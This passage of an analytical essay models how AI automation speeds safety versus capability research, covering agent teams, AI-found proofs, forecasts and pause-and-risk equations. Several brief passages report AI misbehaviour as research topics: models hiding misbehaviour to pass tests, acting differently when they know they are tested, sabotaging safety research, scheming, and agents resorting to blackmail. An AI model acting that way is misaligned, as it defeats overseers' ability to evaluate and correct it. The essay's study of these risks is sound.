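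They fix this by deleting everything except the best solution so far and restarting the agents from it. In one test, a team that had stopped improving gained 1.4 percent when it continued with its history and 9.2 percent when it restarted, and restarting cost about 60 percent as much as continuing. Soares described something similar in human research, where slightly wrong ideas lasted until a new generation replaced them, because the old generation was attached to them. A team of agents can restart immediately, but deciding what to keep is easy only when a score identifies the best solution.

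One of Tan and colleagues' tasks is very close to the experiment Trammell suggested. Agents had to improve the training of a small language model within a fixed total budget. Four independent agents with a quarter of the budget each achieved the same average result as one agent with all of it. Splitting the work therefore did not worsen the average result, and the four agents could in principle finish in about a quarter of the time. A team with the same total budget that shared its results and restarted three times lowered the model's error measure by a further 2 percent.

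These studies show that better organisation can raise the ceiling without better models or more chips. To tell which of Trammell's cases applies, we would need to know how fast the ceiling rises as AI improves. Hambardzumyan and colleagues offer a little evidence. In their formula, the number that governs the benefit of extra agents is 4.854. They took it from experiments with Google's Gemini 3.0 and assumed it would be the same for Gemini 3.1. After fitting the other two numbers to runs with one or two agents, they predicted Gemini 3.1's scores with eight agents to within about 3.6 points. This suggests that the benefit of extra agents depended on how the system organised them and that the better model did not increase it. If that holds more widely, the ceiling will rise only when someone improves the coordination. But this evidence is limited to two successive versions of one model and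 at most eight agents.

These experiments varied the number of agents, their organisation and their working time. None changed how fast an agent thinks while keeping the speed of its own experiments fixed, so they don't directly test Davidson's argument.

### Research without an automatic score

All of these tasks have a program that scores each attempt, which makes parallel work much easier. A hundred agents can try a hundred ideas, and nobody needs judgment to pick the best one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that without such a program, choosing the best team would be a separate problem.

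Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that seven extra GPUs did not make up for unreliable grading. In one version of their experiment, the agents graded their own solutions on test data they selected themselves. Lucky selections and faulty grading code made some bad solutions look excellent, and the system then built on them. With eight GPUs, this version beat 56.8 percent of human competitors after 24 hours and 56.3 percent after 72. A version with reliable grading beat 63.5 percent with a single GPU.

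This is a particular concern for safety research, where a model that hides its misbehaviour can score as well as one that behaves well. Adding agents could then mostly produce more ways to pass a faulty test. Hambardzumyan and colleagues note that many research questions have no single numerical score, and that reducing them to one may not be desirable. Progress on such questions probably depends more on people or AIs who can judge the results, and judging them may become the bottleneck.

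The tasks could also make parallel work look less useful than it is. Many have a maximum score, so returns must eventually diminish however well the agents cooperate. On the network task, two teams of 50 reached the maximum. A research field has no such limit, because extra agents can work on new questions.

The tasks were short, which biases the results the other way. No program in the Kaggle experiments could run for more than nine hours, so agents could go through many rounds of trial and error in three days. A field that depends on three-month training runs gets at most four rounds a year.

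*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) came closer to testing complete research projects. It took five AI papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method and tested whether agents could invent one that beat the existing methods. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in only one of 15 attempts, although that attempt also surpassed the human researchers' solution. Performance stopped improving after about nine hours, and the agents had trouble coordinating parallel experiments. GPT-5 is far behind today's models, so the success rate is now mainly of historical interest. The tasks also came with a fixed question and an automatic grader, so they didn't test whether AI can decide which questions are worth asking.

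### The proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematics is a better test of theoretical work, because its problems can be extremely hard and a computer can still check the answers. Soares based much of his case for long serial work on the history of theory, including Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. AI has since solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for far longer than the 25 years in his example.

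On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, as it reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

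The proof shows that a theoretical problem can be open for 167 years without being decades away from a solution. Anyone who had estimated the time remaining from the problem's age would have been badly wrong. This makes famous slow episodes in the history of science weaker evidence about how long alignment theory will take once AI can do much of the thinking.

The proof is weaker evidence about how long the whole chain of results was. Alpöge and Claude could use what mathematicians had learned since 1859, so their speed is evidence only about the steps that were still missing. We also can't tell from the proof alone whether AI succeeded by thinking quickly or by trying many approaches at once. Mathematics suits both strategies unusually well. Mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, so faster thinking can speed up nearly all the work, and a proof checker can reject failed attempts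 without relying on anyone's judgment.

Computer-checked versions of known proofs provide different evidence. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of a family of algebraic structures, has a human proof of about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version in 24 days, or about 625 pages of the original proof a day.

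The human proof already gave the agents the order of the steps, and knowing the order removes much of the serial dependence. If a late step relies on an earlier theorem, one agent can assume the theorem and work on the late step while another checks the theorem. The mathematicians who first found the proof often couldn't do this, because they did not yet know which theorems they would need. According to Axiom Math, the work exposed errors in the published arguments, but most were minor. A serious error could have forced the agents to redo the later steps that relied on it.

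The 24 days are therefore good evidence that AI agents can divide an enormous job when they have a detailed plan. Wang and colleagues also found their largest gain from teamwork on a task of the same kind, writing a computer-checked proof of a known theorem in analysis. The best of ten teams scored 54.8 out of 100, compared with 19.0 for the best of 100 independent agents.

Alignment theory has no comparable plan, and much of it lacks even a precise statement of what to prove. The Riemann hypothesis was an exact claim from the start, so everyone could agree on what would count as a solution. If researchers can turn an alignment question into an exact claim, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good reason to think the remaining work could take much less than 25 years. It is a much weaker reason to expect them to find the right claim as quickly. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion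 follows from a definition of an honest AI, for example, but not that the definition captures what people mean by honesty.

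## How safety and capability research depend on each other

Faster capability research leaves less time for safety research but may also help it progress. Safety researchers study the models that capability research produces and increasingly use them as assistants. Safety research also helps capability research when a safety method makes a model more useful.

### Two linked equations

To include these effects, we can add one factor to each field's equation for producing ideas:

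growth rate of A = δ_A × R_A^λ × A^(−β) × S^a

growth rate of S = δ_S × R_S^λ × S^(−β) × A^b

A is the stock of capability research and S is the stock of safety research. Each field has its own research input R and its own productivity δ. Both equations use the same λ and β only to keep the example short. If a and b are zero, neither stock affects the other's growth.

The exponent a measures how much safety results also speed up capability research. If a is 0.1, doubling the safety stock makes capability grow 7 percent faster. The exponent b measures how much safety researchers gain from studying stronger models. If b is 0.3, doubling capability makes safety knowledge grow 23 percent faster with the same research input.

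AI systems that do safety research change R_S instead. If they do all the safety research on a fixed amount of compute, R_S rises in proportion to A, which adds λ to the exponent on A. With λ = 0.6, the exponent becomes 0.9, and each doubling of capability makes safety knowledge grow 87 percent faster. With these numbers, safety research gains more from AI labour than from stronger models to study.

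People who favour fast AI development cite both kinds of help to argue that slowing down would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that racing gives researchers less time with each generation of models. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use AI of any given level before a more capable model replaces it.

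For example, suppose capability doubles every year from level 1 to level 8. Safety research produces one unit of knowledge a year with level-1 models, and if we ignore rising difficulty, its speed doubles whenever capability does. Researchers then produce 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units before level 8 arrives. If each level lasts six months instead, they produce half as much.

| Pace of capability research | Safety knowledge after 18 months | Safety knowledge when AI reaches level 8 |
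|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 units | 7 units |
| Doubled | 3.5 units | 3.5 units |

Racing produces more safety knowledge by a given date but less by the time AI reaches a given level of capability. If the danger comes from what AI can do, the last column is the relevant one, and no value of b reverses its result, because b doesn't change how long each level lasts. The date matters more if a careless rival will reach level 8 in 18 months whatever anyone else does. The argument against racing is also weaker if researchers learn the main lesson from a new model almost immediately, since they then lose little by having less time with each model.

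Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that competition would draw people and AI labour away from safety. It would also make some safety results less useful, because finding out that a model is dangerous achieves little if competitive pressure keeps its developer from stopping. Better models also do little to speed up some other protective work, such as passing laws or negotiating international agreements.

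### Spillovers in both directions

Safety work can raise general capability as a side effect, which Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call a capabilities externality in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. One of their examples is training language models on human preferences, which can serve a safety goal but also tends to make models more capable, because users prefer smarter models. Capability work can also improve safety, as when pretraining (training a model on general data before its main task) makes models more accurate and improves several measures of robustness and monitoring.

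They recommend that safety researchers measure a method's effect on general capability as well as on safety. For instance, image classifiers that label pictures more accurately also tend to be better at noticing unusual inputs, but some methods improve this ability without improving accuracy. Measuring both effects gives a rough estimate of the value of a for one method. It misses indirect effects, such as when a safety method makes a product good enough to sell and so pays for more capability research.

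Some researchers argue that they have to advance capability to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of other people are already advancing it, so safety researchers can study stronger models as they arrive, without helping to build them.

Safety findings can also slow capability research if a company acts on them. In August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and the company restricted it to more secure research environments. OpenAI reported that the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the following week. About 85 percent of the freed computing power went to work on other models, so the restriction mostly moved capability research instead of reducing it.

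### How much safety research needed the newest models

Anthropic has said that a major reason it exists is the need to do safety research on "frontier" models, the most capable ones of their time. Critics think that most safety research can use older models or none. A 2026 analysis addressed this disagreement using 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three yearly reviews of technical AI safety. A language model, GPT-5.6-sol, rated how far the central result of each depended on frontier capability, and was able to score 477 of them.

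A score of 1 means the result needed no experiments on AI models, as with a mathematical proof. A score of 2 means weaker models were enough. A score of 3 means stronger models improved the work, although weaker ones also showed the main effect. A score of 4 means the result required a frontier model.

| Score | All 477 contributions | Most-cited quarter (96) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 64.4% | 44.8% |
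| 3 | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 7.3% |

One of the 13 contributions that scored 4 introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a reasoning model to think about safety rules before it answers. OpenAI demonstrated it on o1 before releasing the model. A study of blackmail by AI agents scored 3 because older models also resorted to blackmail.

Scores differ widely between subfields. All 43 contributions on theory scored 1 or 2 (average 1.1), as did 86.5 percent of those on interpretability. Of the contributions on evaluations and benchmarks, 62.5 percent scored 3. Research on controlling and monitoring AI had the largest share of 4s, at 8.9 percent, probably because safeguards against sabotage are hard to test on a model that isn't capable of sabotage.

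The small share of 4s seems fairly robust. When the analyst rescored a sample of 100 papers with instructions that favoured frontier dependence, only 5 percent scored 4. The line between 2 and 3 is much less certain. When the analyst scored ten papers by hand, five of the scores differed from the model's, and in each case the choice was between a 2 and a 3.

The scores compare each paper with the frontier of its own time, so stopping capability research could have prevented more than 2.7 percent of safety results. One study from 2024 scored 2 because it used models such as Llama-2-7B, which was well behind the frontier by then, but a pause that began in 2019 would have prevented that model from being built. If every experiment needed a model no more than two years old, a long pause would eventually stop them all, even if none scored 4. To estimate the effect of a pause, we would need to know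 the oldest model that each result could have used.

The trend suggests that earlier capability progress did matter. The share scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88 percent in 2019–2022 to 61 percent in 2023, after capable chat models appeared, and has hardly changed since.

The sample also leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies and research that nobody could do because the necessary models did not exist. The higher share among highly cited papers is based on only seven papers, and papers about famous models may attract citations simply because the models are famous. The analysis is therefore decent evidence that most published safety research, especially theoretical work, did not need the latest model. We can infer little from it about how much future safety research will gain from AI labour, because the data end before AI agents were doing much of the research.

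### Whether AI adds to early research or multiplies it

If AI will soon do most safety research, it may seem pointless for people to do much of it now. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* traces this view to an assumption that human and AI research add up, so that solving alignment takes a certain total amount of work and it doesn't matter who does it.

Alternatively, human understanding could multiply what AI can do. People would manage AI researchers, and progress would be limited by how well they direct the work and judge the results. What they learn today would then make every later hour of AI labour more productive.

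Suppose people do 10,000 researcher-years of safety research before AI takes over from them. The table shows how much doubling this early work would raise the total. In the multiplicative column, the total is early work times AI work.

| Later AI work, in researcher-years | Gain if the two add | Gain if they multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 9% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 100% |

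If AI does 100,000 researcher-years of work in a year, then in the additive model all the early research is worth about five weeks of delay at the end. This is a strong argument for trying to gain time later instead of doing research now. In the multiplicative model, early research stays important however much AI labour there is.

A model can add early ideas and AI labour, which treats them as perfect substitutes, or multiply them, which sets their elasticity of substitution to 1. Whitfill and Wu use this measure for labour and compute. If the elasticity between early ideas and AI labour is below 1, early ideas put a ceiling on what AI labour can achieve.

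The multiplicative model holds only if AI cannot build the base of ideas itself. If AI could rediscover ten years of human work in a month, that work would save only a month. A month might still be valuable just before a dangerous capability arrives, but it is a much smaller benefit than doubling everything that follows.

One commenter on the essay doubted that human expertise in a particular problem would be the bottleneck for long. The commenter expected the difficulty of using powerful AI safely to hold developers back, and so preferred to work on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI on work they cannot easily check themselves. Better oversight would help with every problem at once. Because it is also early research that multiplies later AI labour, the disagreement is mainly about which early research to do. The commenter also recommended problems that will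 be hard to speed up with AI, such as very conceptual ones, and problems that a few years of human work could turn into ones that AI can speed up.

Another commenter found language models useful only for questions the commenter could almost answer already, because they could then recognise a wrong answer. This fits the multiplicative model and suggests that the multiplier can be negative, since someone who can't judge the output may end up worse off with more of it.

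### Which field AI speeds up first

The order in which safety and capability research are automated could matter more than the size of the eventual speed-up. If capability research becomes ten times as fast in 2030 and safety research does so in 2032, then in those two years capability research makes as much progress as it would have made in twenty years at the old pace, while safety research makes only two years' worth.

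Cotton-Barratt analyses this in terms of a safety tax, the investment developers need to make to stay safe at a given level of capability. Automating capability research before safety research raises the tax. If AI does all the capability research and people do all the safety research, a hundredfold rise in AI efficiency gives capability research a hundred times as much labour. Safety research would need a hundred times as many people to get the same boost.

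He expects the tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately smarter than people. A system about as smart as a human has few ways to threaten humanity, since it would struggle to build a power base or run a rival AI laboratory. By the time AI is vastly smarter than people, researchers will probably have worked out general methods for making it safe. In the period between, some fields may be automated to a superhuman level while others are not. Before that period, people automate research at human speed, so no field can get very far ahead. After it, AI can probably do every kind of research, and progress depends mostly on where developers put their compute.

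By this argument alone, safety research could also get ahead. Cotton-Barratt thinks capability research is more likely to do so, because capability is easier to measure and because good safety research may take philosophical skill to recognise which directions are safer. He suspects that both advantages will fade as AI gets better at judging research directly. A less hopeful commenter gave superintelligent AI a 30 or 40 percent chance of being philosophically competent by default, even if it was trying to do what people wanted. If the commenter is right, the tax could stay high for longer than Cotton-Barratt expects.

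A January 2026 forecast compared the two fields in more detail and concluded that most areas of capability research would get a tenfold speed-up before most areas of safety research. Its author chose five areas in each field and scored them from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for areas that should be easier to speed up with AI. The scores combine the author's judgments with those of three AI models. The table averages the scores across each field's five areas.

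| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plenty of data to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
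| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.5 |

Building software that helps AI models act as agents scored highest, at 7.35, followed by the efficiency of training and running models, at 7.09. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04. The scores for safety and capability research overlap, though. Interpretability, AI control and testing for dangerous capabilities all scored higher than improving pretraining algorithms, which scored only 5.37 because it needs so much compute.

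The result depends heavily on the feedback factor. Without it, capability research's lead shrinks from 1.24 points to 0.08. Raising the weight on compute from 2.5 to about 5.4 would remove the lead, and anyone who thinks labour and compute are poor substitutes could plausibly make that change. The scores have no units of time, so a lead of 1.24 points could mean a few months or many years.

One commenter challenged the feedback scores indirectly. As AI becomes able to do week-long tasks, a company will need a long time to see whether a change has made it better at them, while many alignment experiments can still use tasks that take minutes or hours. Capability researchers would then have to find faster substitutes for the long tests. For pretraining, they can already measure how well a model predicts text, and efficiency research needs no substitute because it holds capability fixed. But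 other capability research could lose much of its advantage in feedback, the factor that decides the forecast.

The same commenter pointed out that AI systems may not be scheming, in which case safety research might keep up. The author agreed that a better model would treat the two possibilities separately, but leaving out the risk of scheming doesn't change the conclusion, since capability research still leads by 0.94 points. Another commenter suggested that some safety work has an advantage because it can benefit from large quantities of mediocre output. Researchers who test safeguards can use thousands of simulated attacks even if most would fool only amateurs, whereas thousands of mediocre ideas for pretraining are probably worth very little.

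### Checking automated safety research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the feedback problem by dividing research by how people evaluate it. In some work, success means raising a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but people can still judge it well by running more experiments and checking the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, people can only think and argue about whether an answer is right, and they often keep disagreeing.

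Capability research has many useful metrics, though it also involves ordinary scientific judgment. Much of alignment research is ordinary science too, including most experiments on existing models, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating that part. Companies also have a commercial reason to stop AI from cheating on its tests or flattering its users, because these are problems for capability research too. Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual work, such as identifying new threats or deciding whether an overall safety plan is sound.

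He proposes automating the experimental part first and using it to help automate the rest. A large workforce of AI researchers could test many ways of supervising AI, including its work on conceptual questions, and could study how models behave when nobody can check their answers. This gives safety research a feedback loop of its own. The loop would fail if the AI researchers deliberately sabotaged their work, or if capability research moved so fast that nobody had time to use these AI researchers.

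Carlsmith also argues that any AI capable of taking control from humans would probably be able to do alignment research as well as top human experts. If so, developers will have AI that can do this research before they lose control, and the danger is that they fail to get trustworthy work out of it in time. The January forecast is mainly about how easily AI can speed up each field, but on Carlsmith's account, how easily it can speed up safety research depends partly on how hard people prepare.

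More capable models can also make feedback on safety worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a test which seems realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next, and a model that knows it is being tested may behave differently in real use. Surprisingly, OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about what a test was meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models even where they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour. Safety researchers have to keep rebuilding their tests as capability rises, which lowers b in the equations.

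### What OpenAI's agents can do

On research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the estimated share that agents completed on their own rose from 13 percent in March 2026 to 35 percent in October, according to internal OpenAI figures. But success varied greatly with the kind of work. Two of the rates below come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

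| Kind of task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

If a project needed one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, agents would complete all five without help 1.4 percent of the time. Rates vary less across broader categories. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* gives 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

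OpenAI's figures don't separate safety from capability research, so they can't show directly which is ahead, but they cast some doubt on the January forecast's ranking. The forecast put the efficiency of training and running models near the top, but agents did worst at writing code for running models. It also ranked testing for dangerous capabilities highest among the safety areas, and that work requires evaluation environments, an area where agents did nearly as badly. Low success rates don't rule out a large speed-up, though, because an agent that can't finish a task alone may still save a researcher a lot of time.

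The rise since March may also overstate how much the agents improved. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

In the same article, pretraining researchers who worked on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training (the later stages of training) and in safety monitoring attributed every idea they named to people. Post-training is mostly capability research by the forecast's definition, so these accounts do not simply show AI contributing ideas to capability research before safety research. They fit the view that AI contributes ideas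 first where feedback is clearest, since pretraining has an unusually good measure of success, but they are the recollections of a few researchers.

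## Safety and capability research in one model of risk

Two linked equations can show how fast safety and capability research advance, but to estimate the probability of catastrophe, a modeller must also connect the stocks of both kinds of research to risk. The simplest connection is a threshold, the amount of safety work that researchers must finish before advanced AI arrives. A more detailed model tracks the hazard month by month as capability raises it and safety knowledge lowers it.

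### A threshold for safety research

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, used a threshold to work out how quickly philanthropists should spend the money they had set aside for AI safety. The money buys research and influence over AI developers. The stock of research, R, changes each year by

x^0.3 × R^α − 0.03 × R

where x is yearly spending on research. Because of the exponent of 0.3, doubling the spending produces only 23 percent more research a year. Spreading a fixed budget over two years instead of one produces 62 percent more research in total. This is crowding, with dollars in place of researchers.

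The last term represents ageing, with old results losing 3 percent of their value a year, so half the stock is gone after 23 years. Cook, who chose the numbers, guessed that 1 to 30 percent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. At 3 percent a year, 43 percent would be left, so the default assumes that other safety research lasts longer.

The exponent α is zero by default. Cook and Corlouer set it to −0.5 for research that is "highly serial", in which case doubling the stock cuts the yearly gain from the same spending by 29 percent. In the terms used for capability research, this is depletion. Despite the name, it does not require results to come in any particular order, and enough money could still buy any amount of research in a month.

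Research and influence together make up preparedness, P. If AGI arrives now, the chance that it goes well is

1 / (1 + e^(−l(P − P₀)))

P₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50 percent chance, and l sets how sharply the chance rises around it, so the threshold is soft. In the "hard" version, the chance starts at 4 percent, where an extra unit of preparedness adds less than a sixth of what it would add at 50 percent. Further spending can therefore raise the probability by increasing amounts even as it produces diminishing amounts of research.

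The best spending rate in the model, taking into account the range of possible arrival dates, is usually between 5 and 35 percent of the money each year. Funders were spending at most 3 percent at the time. The result depends on about 40 inputs, and Cook reports thinking about each for at least five minutes, though sometimes no longer. When he allowed for uncertainty about nearly all of them, the best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year.

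The arrival date in this model doesn't depend on what anyone does, and capability has no effect on safety research, so the model can show when to spend money but not whether to slow AI down. Gan includes both safety and capability research, so the choice of where to put compute changes both the arrival dates and the risk.

### Capability, knowledge and hazard

Gan's scenario, which follows one company from fully automated software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts, has three main equations:

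monthly gain in capability = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

monthly gain in safety knowledge = σ(F) × y(s)

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × monthly gain in capability] × e^(−S)

| Symbol | Meaning | Main scenario |
|---|---|---|
| F | Capability | Rises from 0 to 1 |
| K | The company's total compute | Doubles every 6 months |
| x | Share of compute used for capability research | 50% at full speed |
| s | Share of compute used for safety research | 5% at full speed |
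| φ(F) | Research speed with an AI of capability F, for given compute | Rises tenfold |
| ε | Response of research speed to compute | 0.5 |
| S | Safety knowledge | Starts at 0 |
| σ(F) | Knowledge gained per month when s is 5% | 0.086 throughout |
| y(s) | Effect of a different safety share on learning | 1 when s is 5% |
| h(F) | Hazard per month of having an AI of capability F | Rises from 0.002 to 2.82 |
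| k(F) | Hazard per unit of capability gained | Adds as much as h(F) at full speed |

The exponent ε has the same role as the duplication exponent λ. Here σ is the yield of safety research, not an elasticity. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to raise its capability index from 0 to 1. Its compute grows eightfold, which multiplies research speed by 2.8, and better AI multiplies research speed by another ten. Capability therefore rises from 0.5 to 1 in the last three months.

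The hazard is proportional to e^(−S), where S is the stock of safety knowledge, so adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves the hazard from every later model. A month of safety research using 5 percent of compute removes 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard.

Extra compute speeds this up, but with steeply diminishing returns:

y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)

Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because the company can learn from models it has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share.

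| Share of compute for safety | Learning speed | Months to halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 16.1 |
| 5% | 1 | 8.0 |
| 25% | 1.62 | 5.0 |
| 55% | 2.16 | 3.7 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.9 |

In the model, increasing safety research's share of compute twentyfold increases learning by a factor of only 2.74. Returns diminish with the amount of compute used at one time (crowding), but not as research progresses (depletion), so the sixth halving takes no longer than the first.

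### What a month of delay buys

The hazard has two parts, following a distinction Bostrom drew in 2014. State hazard, h(F), accumulates for as long as an AI of a given capability exists. Step hazard, k(F), comes from building a more capable AI, and depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes.

Suppose that state hazard is 0.02 a month and the next tenth of the capability index carries a step hazard of 0.04. A company that covers that tenth in two months incurs 0.04 of each kind, or 0.08 in total. A company that takes four months incurs 0.08 of state hazard and the same 0.04 of step hazard, for a total of 0.12, which is 0.04 more.

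In return, the slower company gets two more months of safety research, which at the usual share reduces all later hazard by 16 percent. If the remaining hazard totals 1, the delay removes 0.16 and is clearly worth it. If the remaining hazard is only 0.1, the delay removes 0.016 and makes things worse overall.

Gan turns this into a rule for a short pause in capability research:

net saving per month = (knowledge gained per month × hazard still ahead) − state hazard of waiting

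A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, because 1 − e^(−1.39) ≈ 0.75. At the start of the scenario, a month's pause therefore reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The reduction shrinks as development proceeds, and after 15.9 months a pause increases the hazard, by which time the existing AI is dangerous to keep and little of the total hazard remains.

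If a company learns nothing from safety research, moving more slowly through every level only adds state hazard. In the main scenario, cutting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the company afterwards spends less time at the dangerous levels.

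Some of the benefit of an early pause in this model is therefore unrelated to research and depends on the assumption that a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. Many people instead fear that chips stockpiled during a pause would cause a dangerously sudden jump when it ended.

### The minimum learning time

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the hazard and a deadline for development. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The deadline requires the company to reach each level of capability no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, which gives it 30 months in all.

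Without any safety knowledge, the final AI has a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The company therefore needs

S = ln 57 = 4.05

which is 5.8 halvings. With all its compute in safety research, it gains 0.086 × 2.74 = 0.236 a month, and 4.05 / 0.236 gives 17.2 months. No rearrangement of the work can shorten this, because the formula already assumes the fastest possible learning throughout.

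If safety research were less productive, the time would rise in proportion. Below 57 percent of the assumed productivity, the time would exceed 30 months and no policy could keep both promises. Even above that level, success isn't guaranteed, because a company that uses all its compute for safety never develops the final AI.

Gan therefore also constructs a plan that works, called learn-then-replay, in which the company freezes capability for a year and puts all its compute into safety research. By the end of that year its compute has quadrupled, so an eighth of it equals the half that capability research would have used a year earlier. The company uses that eighth to repeat the full-speed path exactly a year late and gives the rest to safety.

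Developing the final AI at full pace adds step hazard equal to the state hazard, so this plan needs one more halving than the minimum, for a total of 4.74 units of knowledge. The plan can fulfil both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly 69 percent, the year of learning supplies 1.96 units and the replay supplies 2.78.

The chance of catastrophe is then 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. This comparison understates the improvement because the 75 percent figure assumes fully productive safety research. If research were half as productive and the AI just as dangerous, the risk at full speed would be 93.5 percent. With fully productive research, the risk under learn-then-replay would be 2 percent.

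Under the plan, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator can be sure of the full productivity, the plan of this type with the smallest loss to customers has a learning phase of 7.5 months. Customers then lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and an 8 percent risk remains.

The risk is low under learn-then-replay because the hazard stays far below its ceiling until near the end. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent.

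### The judgments behind the numbers

The main inputs include the 18 months, the 75 percent risk at full speed and the year that China would need to catch up if American companies stopped. They come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example" and stresses that the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment are uncertain.

Gan derives the productivity of safety research from a fourth number, the AI Futures Project's suggestion that the risk could fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual safety share and no growth in compute. That is a large reinterpretation, since the assessors might also reduce risk by making companies use safer designs or withdraw a misbehaving model.

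To check how much depends on this judgment, suppose that a year's pause would reduce the risk to 60 percent instead of 40. Refitting Gan's equation then gives a yield of 0.037 a month instead of 0.086. The refitted model must also treat the final AI as less dangerous than before, because the risk at full speed must still be 75 percent even though the company has less knowledge. The company now needs only a 23-fold reduction in hazard, but this would take 31.5 months even if it put all its compute into safety research. It therefore can't keep both promises if the ceiling is unchanged.

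Gan also reruns the scenario with a full-speed risk of 25, 10 or 5 percent and gets the same minimum productivity each time. This is weak evidence that the result is robust, because the ceiling falls along with the risk, to 0.0018 a month in the last case. If the risk fell to 25 percent and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the minimum learning time would drop from 17.2 months to about 10.5.

The assumption of a constant yield also matters. If each halving of the hazard took 20 percent longer than the one before, the 5.8 halvings would take 28 months at full effort, leaving almost no time to develop the AI. Gan has no evidence against such diminishing returns, and estimates for other fields give good reason to expect some.

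The assumed allocation of compute has slightly better support. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic in which safety used about 6 percent of research compute in one week of 2026. In the scenario, safety gets 5 percent of all compute, or 9 percent of research compute.

### Shares of compute and amounts of compute

Capability research depends on xK, the amount of compute it uses, while safety research depends only on s, its share of the compute. If both shares stay constant, growing compute and better AI speed up capability research but, in the main scenario, have no effect on the speed of safety research.

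This assumption is pessimistic because AI labour and larger experiments ought to help safety research at least a little, even if they help capability research more. In one variation, Gan lets the half of safety learning that uses compute grow with the square root of the compute used. The same 57-fold reduction would then take at least 12.5 months instead of 17.2.

The assumption also makes time look much more valuable than compute, because knowledge grows in direct proportion to time but only weakly with the safety share. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same equations to three competing companies. The companies take 18 months when they race and 69 months under a common limit on capability research chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

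| Policy for all three companies | Safety knowledge at the end | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing, 5% of compute for safety | 1.6 | 75% |
| Racing, 25% of compute for safety | 2.5 | 53.6% |
| Common limit, 5% of compute for safety | 5.9 | 4.1% |

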